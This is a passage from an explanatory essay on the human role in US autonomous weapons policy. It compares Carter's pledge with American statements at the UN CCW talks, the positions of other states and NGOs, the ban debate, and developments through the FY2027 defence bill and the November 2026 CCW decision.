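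Two other provisions deal with what happens after a mistake. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each system's choice of targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. These would help investigators, but Carter's point about retracing an AI system's reasoning applies here too, and a stored log of inputs and outputs may not explain much. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, at a time when the department was asking Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

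The draft's only flat prohibition is on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that it went to the full Senate five days later as S. 4784. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats blocked it on 14 July in protest at the administration's handling of the war with Iran. The dispute did not concern autonomous weapons. The vote to bring the bill to the floor was 50 to 46, short of the sixty needed. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 to 212.

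POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and conduct, explained in September that the Senate could still negotiate with the House using the committee's text. The negotiators could keep the language on human judgment, weaken it or drop it. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, so the human role in American autonomous weapons still rests, as it did under Carter, on a directive that the department can rewrite by itself.

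## How the pledge compared with positions at the UN talks

Throughout Carter's two years as Secretary, governments were discussing whether to have a treaty, which would be much harder to rewrite than a directive. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. No public remark by Carter about these talks has come to light. But when American diplomats explained his directive to other governments there, they made it sound far more permissive than he did.

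### How the talks worked

*Conventional arms control*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the CCW as an umbrella treaty. The main text provides a framework, and separate protocols cover particular weapons. In 1995 the treaty's members used a protocol to ban blinding lasers in advance, and campaigners hoped they would do the same for autonomous weapons.

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 123 members in 2016 could block a proposal. Governments that want stronger rules than the CCW will accept have to negotiate them outside it, and they have done so twice. When the CCW produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada started separate negotiations that led to the Mine Ban Treaty a year later. Norway later did the same for cluster munitions. In *Report on Activities*, an account of the April 2016 meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham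 (2016) suggested that route for autonomous weapons if the CCW failed to act.

The meeting of 13–17 April 2015 was an informal discussion among 90 countries. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chairman was to report on it "under his or her own responsibility", so the report committed nobody else. In April 2016, 94 countries met and agreed to recommend that a formal group of experts take over. The CCW's five-yearly review conference set up that group on 16 December. Russia thought it was too early but did not block the decision (Abramson, 2017, *Talks to Explore ‘Killer Robots’ Ban*). When Carter left office five weeks later, the countries had agreed only to continue the talks.

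### What the American diplomats said

Michael Meier gave the American opening statement in 2015 and 2016. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Meier (2015) told the other delegations that Directive 3000.09 did not set an American position on future lethal autonomous weapons, and that it "neither encourages nor prohibits" their development. He thought it premature to decide where the talks should lead. Meier (2016) used the same wording in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*. Five months later, Carter told reporters that there would "never be true autonomy" in the use of force. The directive was still the same, though a foreign diplomat who had heard Meier and then read Carter could reasonably have concluded that American policy had changed.

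Some of the difference is in vocabulary. In 2016 Meier said that existing systems such as Patriot and Aegis "are not 'lethal autonomous weapons'", because the talks were about future ones. But under the directive, Aegis in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon. The Americans had also used the term inconsistently. In *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), the U.S. Delegation told the meeting that American policy already permitted "human-supervised lethal autonomous weapons" for some kinds of defence.

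Meier's narrower use of "autonomous" was common in Geneva. Wareham names sixteen states, including Russia and the United Kingdom, that affirmed in April 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. So Carter was talking much as the diplomats did when he used "autonomous" for something more advanced than Aegis. But in their sense of the word, his "never" would have ruled out the future weapons that the talks were about, a serious commitment that Meier was careful not to make.

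Meier and Carter held similar views of the human role. Meier preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because the relationship between people and the machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not just the decision to attack. Carter's comparison of a machine with a subordinate under orders gives humans much the same role. According to Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, the US also argued that no "one size fits all" standard existed and that "flexible policy standards" were necessary. Carter's "always" is compatible with flexible standards only if the required human role is very loosely defined.

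The US did not support new law. Meier wanted the December conference to start work on a non-binding document about weapons reviews, the checks a government makes before it acquires a weapon. He insisted that it would not endorse autonomous weapons. The conference urged states without legal reviews to begin them, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

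Neither of Meier's statements mentions Carter or a similar pledge. Carter did not run the delegation, which answered to the State Department, but there is no sign that anyone in the government tried to turn the pledge into an international commitment.

### Meaningful human control

The campaigners' alternative was meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes (2016) derived it from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to the April 2016 talks. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantial sense.

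Richard Moyes, from the British group Article 36, told the delegates what such control would need: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the objective and its surroundings, timely human judgment and action, and a framework for accountability. The Pentagon would have accepted much of this, because its directive already required realistic testing, trained operators and controls they could understand. The disagreement was over what counted as "timely" judgment. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted people to keep control of choosing targets and of each separate attack. If Work gave machines his orders to the *Lexington*'s pilots, the orders could pass the American test but would fail the campaign's, because he would have ranked the kinds of ship and nobody would have judged the attack on a particular one.

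Many delegations complained that "meaningful" was subjective, and Meier agreed. The complaint was fair, but "appropriate" is hardly more precise. The April 2016 recommendations used "appropriate human involvement", which the chairman, Michael Biontino of Germany, called a "rapprochement" between the two standards. Wareham called the phrase awkward. That November, Carter predicted that the public would insist on a human being "involved". The similar wording is probably a coincidence, but people use such words when they want to agree without deciding what the human has to do.

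### Where other governments and the Red Cross stood

The United Kingdom opposed a ban, arguing that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define". According to Wareham's report, it then defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that would understand a commander's higher intent, "and perhaps more importantly why" the commander held it, and would decide for itself whether to act or hold back, without human oversight. Acheson objected that some states were defining these weapons so futuristically that the definition would never cover anything they might build. The British definition also fits awkwardly with Carter's comparison. A good subordinate grasps what the commander wants and why, so a machine that really behaved like one while out of contact with its base would come close to the weapon the British described.

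The Netherlands accepted the campaigners' standard but not their treaty. It said that it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but that it could not support a moratorium, and it thought existing law was sufficient. Poland came closest to Carter's language when it said that a human should always be involved in the targeting process.

Fourteen states were calling for a preemptive ban by the end of the April 2016 meeting: Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe. Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela joined them in December. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) put the new total at 19. Also in December, China said for the first time that it saw a need for a new international instrument, but the campaign did not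 count it as a supporter of the ban.

Cuba told the April meeting that machines may "in no circumstances" decide to take human lives. Egypt asked why it was difficult to ban the weapons if everyone agreed that they did not exist, and what purpose national policies on them served. The American directive was the best-known of those policies. Its review process makes sense only if the Pentagon might one day want to approve such a weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the word "never" in Carter's pledge.

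The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, said in the subtitle of its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2016) that decisions to kill and destroy are "a human responsibility". It had not joined the call for a ban. In *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), it observed that government experts broadly agreed on keeping "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control, but were less clear about what this required.

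Human Rights Watch, a founder of the campaign, wanted a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It gave its reasons in *Making the Case* (2016), published with Harvard's law clinic before the December conference.

| Position in 2016 | Human role required | In every attack? | New treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | A human being in decision-making about force | Not specified | No known view |
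| US delegation | Appropriate levels of human judgment, from development to use | No | No, a non-binding document on weapons reviews |
| United Kingdom | An operator who is responsible, along with the chain of command | Not specified | No ban |
| Netherlands | Meaningful human control over deployment | Not specified | No moratorium; existing law sufficient |
| States calling for a ban (14 in April, 19 in December) | No common standard; Cuba wanted human oversight of targeting and attack | Varied | Yes, a ban |
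| ICRC | Human responsibility for decisions to kill and destroy | Left open | Had not called for a ban |
| Human Rights Watch | Meaningful human control | Yes | Yes, a ban |

### The argument over a ban

Human Rights Watch's legal case bears on whether orders given beforehand are enough. The laws of war forbid an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. Both the harm and the gain depend on conditions when the weapon strikes, which may have changed since its launch. A commander who sends out a fully autonomous weapon has to trust a programmer's prediction of how it will behave in circumstances that neither of them has seen. The group argued that deploying the weapon "is not equivalent to the decision to attack".

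Its second argument was that blame would be hard to assign. If a machine attacks civilians in a way that could not have been foreseen, the commander did not order the attack. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but a machine has no criminal intent, so it may not have committed a crime. Victims would gain little by suing in the US, where the government is presumptively immune, as are contractors who built what it specified. Carter had more faith in careful procedure, but in 2022 he ran into the same difficulty.

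Human Rights Watch also expected machines to remain poor at telling a fighter from a civilian, since this can depend on tone of voice or body language. This was the weakest part of its case, because machines may improve. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), the group added the moral argument that humans should make decisions to use force because they can apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation.

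Defenders of autonomous weapons replied that armies could confine them to places like deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch had heard a similar argument for cluster munitions, which governments had defended with the example of a lone military target in an empty desert. Armies then used cluster munitions in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

Campaigners often appealed to the Martens Clause, an old provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. In April 2015, the US delegation replied that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, "much less a weapon that does not currently exist", and warned against confusing what is illegal with what is "morally undesirable".

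That may be right about the law as it stood, but the campaigners wanted a new law, and the lack of an existing ban is not a reason to oppose one. The delegation's better argument was the practical one that autonomy might continue the trend toward more precise weapons and so spare civilians. It might even make governments more willing to send peacekeepers to stop atrocities. The Americans also pointed out that war violates human dignity whatever weapons are used.

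The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Paul Scharre then worked, argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that a ban based on existing technology made little sense. If sensors can help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians, they might also help a weapon avoid civilians. CNAS proposed asking instead which decisions people would still want to make if they had all the technology they could imagine.

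Its own, fairly demanding answer was that people must have enough information about the weapon, the targets and the specific context, and enough time, to judge that the attacks are lawful. They must also be able to decide when the weapon is no longer appropriate and the attacks should stop. The answer did not require them to watch the weapon in real time, which nobody can do with many cruise missiles, but it did require limits on the weapon's autonomy so that a failure would not become a catastrophe.

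CNAS and Human Rights Watch differ mainly on how far in advance a person can make an informed judgment. For a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, CNAS seems right, because little can change in that time. When a weapon has searched near a town for several hours, the launching officer's information is no longer much use, and Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument. Carter's pledge to keep a human being in decision-making does not distinguish between these cases.

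### The 2018 paper and the 2019 principles

The United States gave its fullest account of the human role nineteen months after Carter left office, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the new expert group. The US argued that the important thing was for machines to carry out what commanders and operators intend. It called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that less human involvement would sometimes be more appropriate, because a machine can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner. It also said the directive's wording reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting.

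The US then distinguished judgment from control. It gave the example of an operator who reflexively approves every strike a computer recommends, and so controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Roff and Moyes had used nearly the same example to argue that control must be meaningful, but the US concluded that control was the wrong thing to ask for. It added that taking control away from a person can sometimes serve human intentions better, and cited an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

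The paper also partly answers Human Rights Watch's point about timing. If a ceasefire begins after someone has authorised an attack, the US would count the attack as unintended, and the directive's time limit on engagements is meant to prevent it. The limit helps with a ceasefire but does not protect a school bus that arrives before the time runs out.

Some missiles and shells sense a category of target, such as an enemy radar, and guide themselves to it. The US argued that this doesn't delegate any decision to the machine, since the programming only carries out the intentions of the people who fired it. If that is right, Carter's pledge is very easy to keep, because a machine that picks its own target makes no decision and there is always a human being in the decision-making.

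The US also opposed new international standards, arguing that technology might soon make them obsolete, but it did accept a shared principle of human responsibility. *Statement on the Way Forward* (Wareham, 2018) welcomed the expert group's affirmation of that responsibility that year. In November 2019, the CCW's members endorsed a set of guiding principles by consensus, including one that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained" because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The Arms Control Association reported that members at the same meeting could not agree to start work on a legal instrument.

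This is the closest international equivalent to Carter's pledge. Like his explanation of the morning after an airstrike, it concerns who is accountable for the result. It does not require a person to approve or watch each attack, and it is not binding. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the experts the following September, the US maintained that the law of war contains no requirement for "human control" as such.

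### The decision of November 2026

By March 2026 several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term. The experts at the UN talks finished their work on 5 September with a report that left room for a decision in November. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

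Support for a treaty had grown a great deal since Carter's time. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the November conference. The figure is not directly comparable with the 19 states of 2016, because a binding instrument could restrict some autonomous weapons without banning them all. The Red Cross's position had also changed. Before the conference met, PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that the Red Cross president had joined the UN Secretary-General in a renewed call for international rules.

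The CCW decides by consensus, which still gave reluctant governments a great deal of power. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia held up the conference with a dispute over the rights of observers. On 21 November the members still agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They gave experts two years to draw up a text and left open whether it would be legally binding. Russia resisted binding rules, and the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Meier had also wanted a non-binding document in 2016, though only about weapons reviews. Either Russia or the US could still block a binding text.
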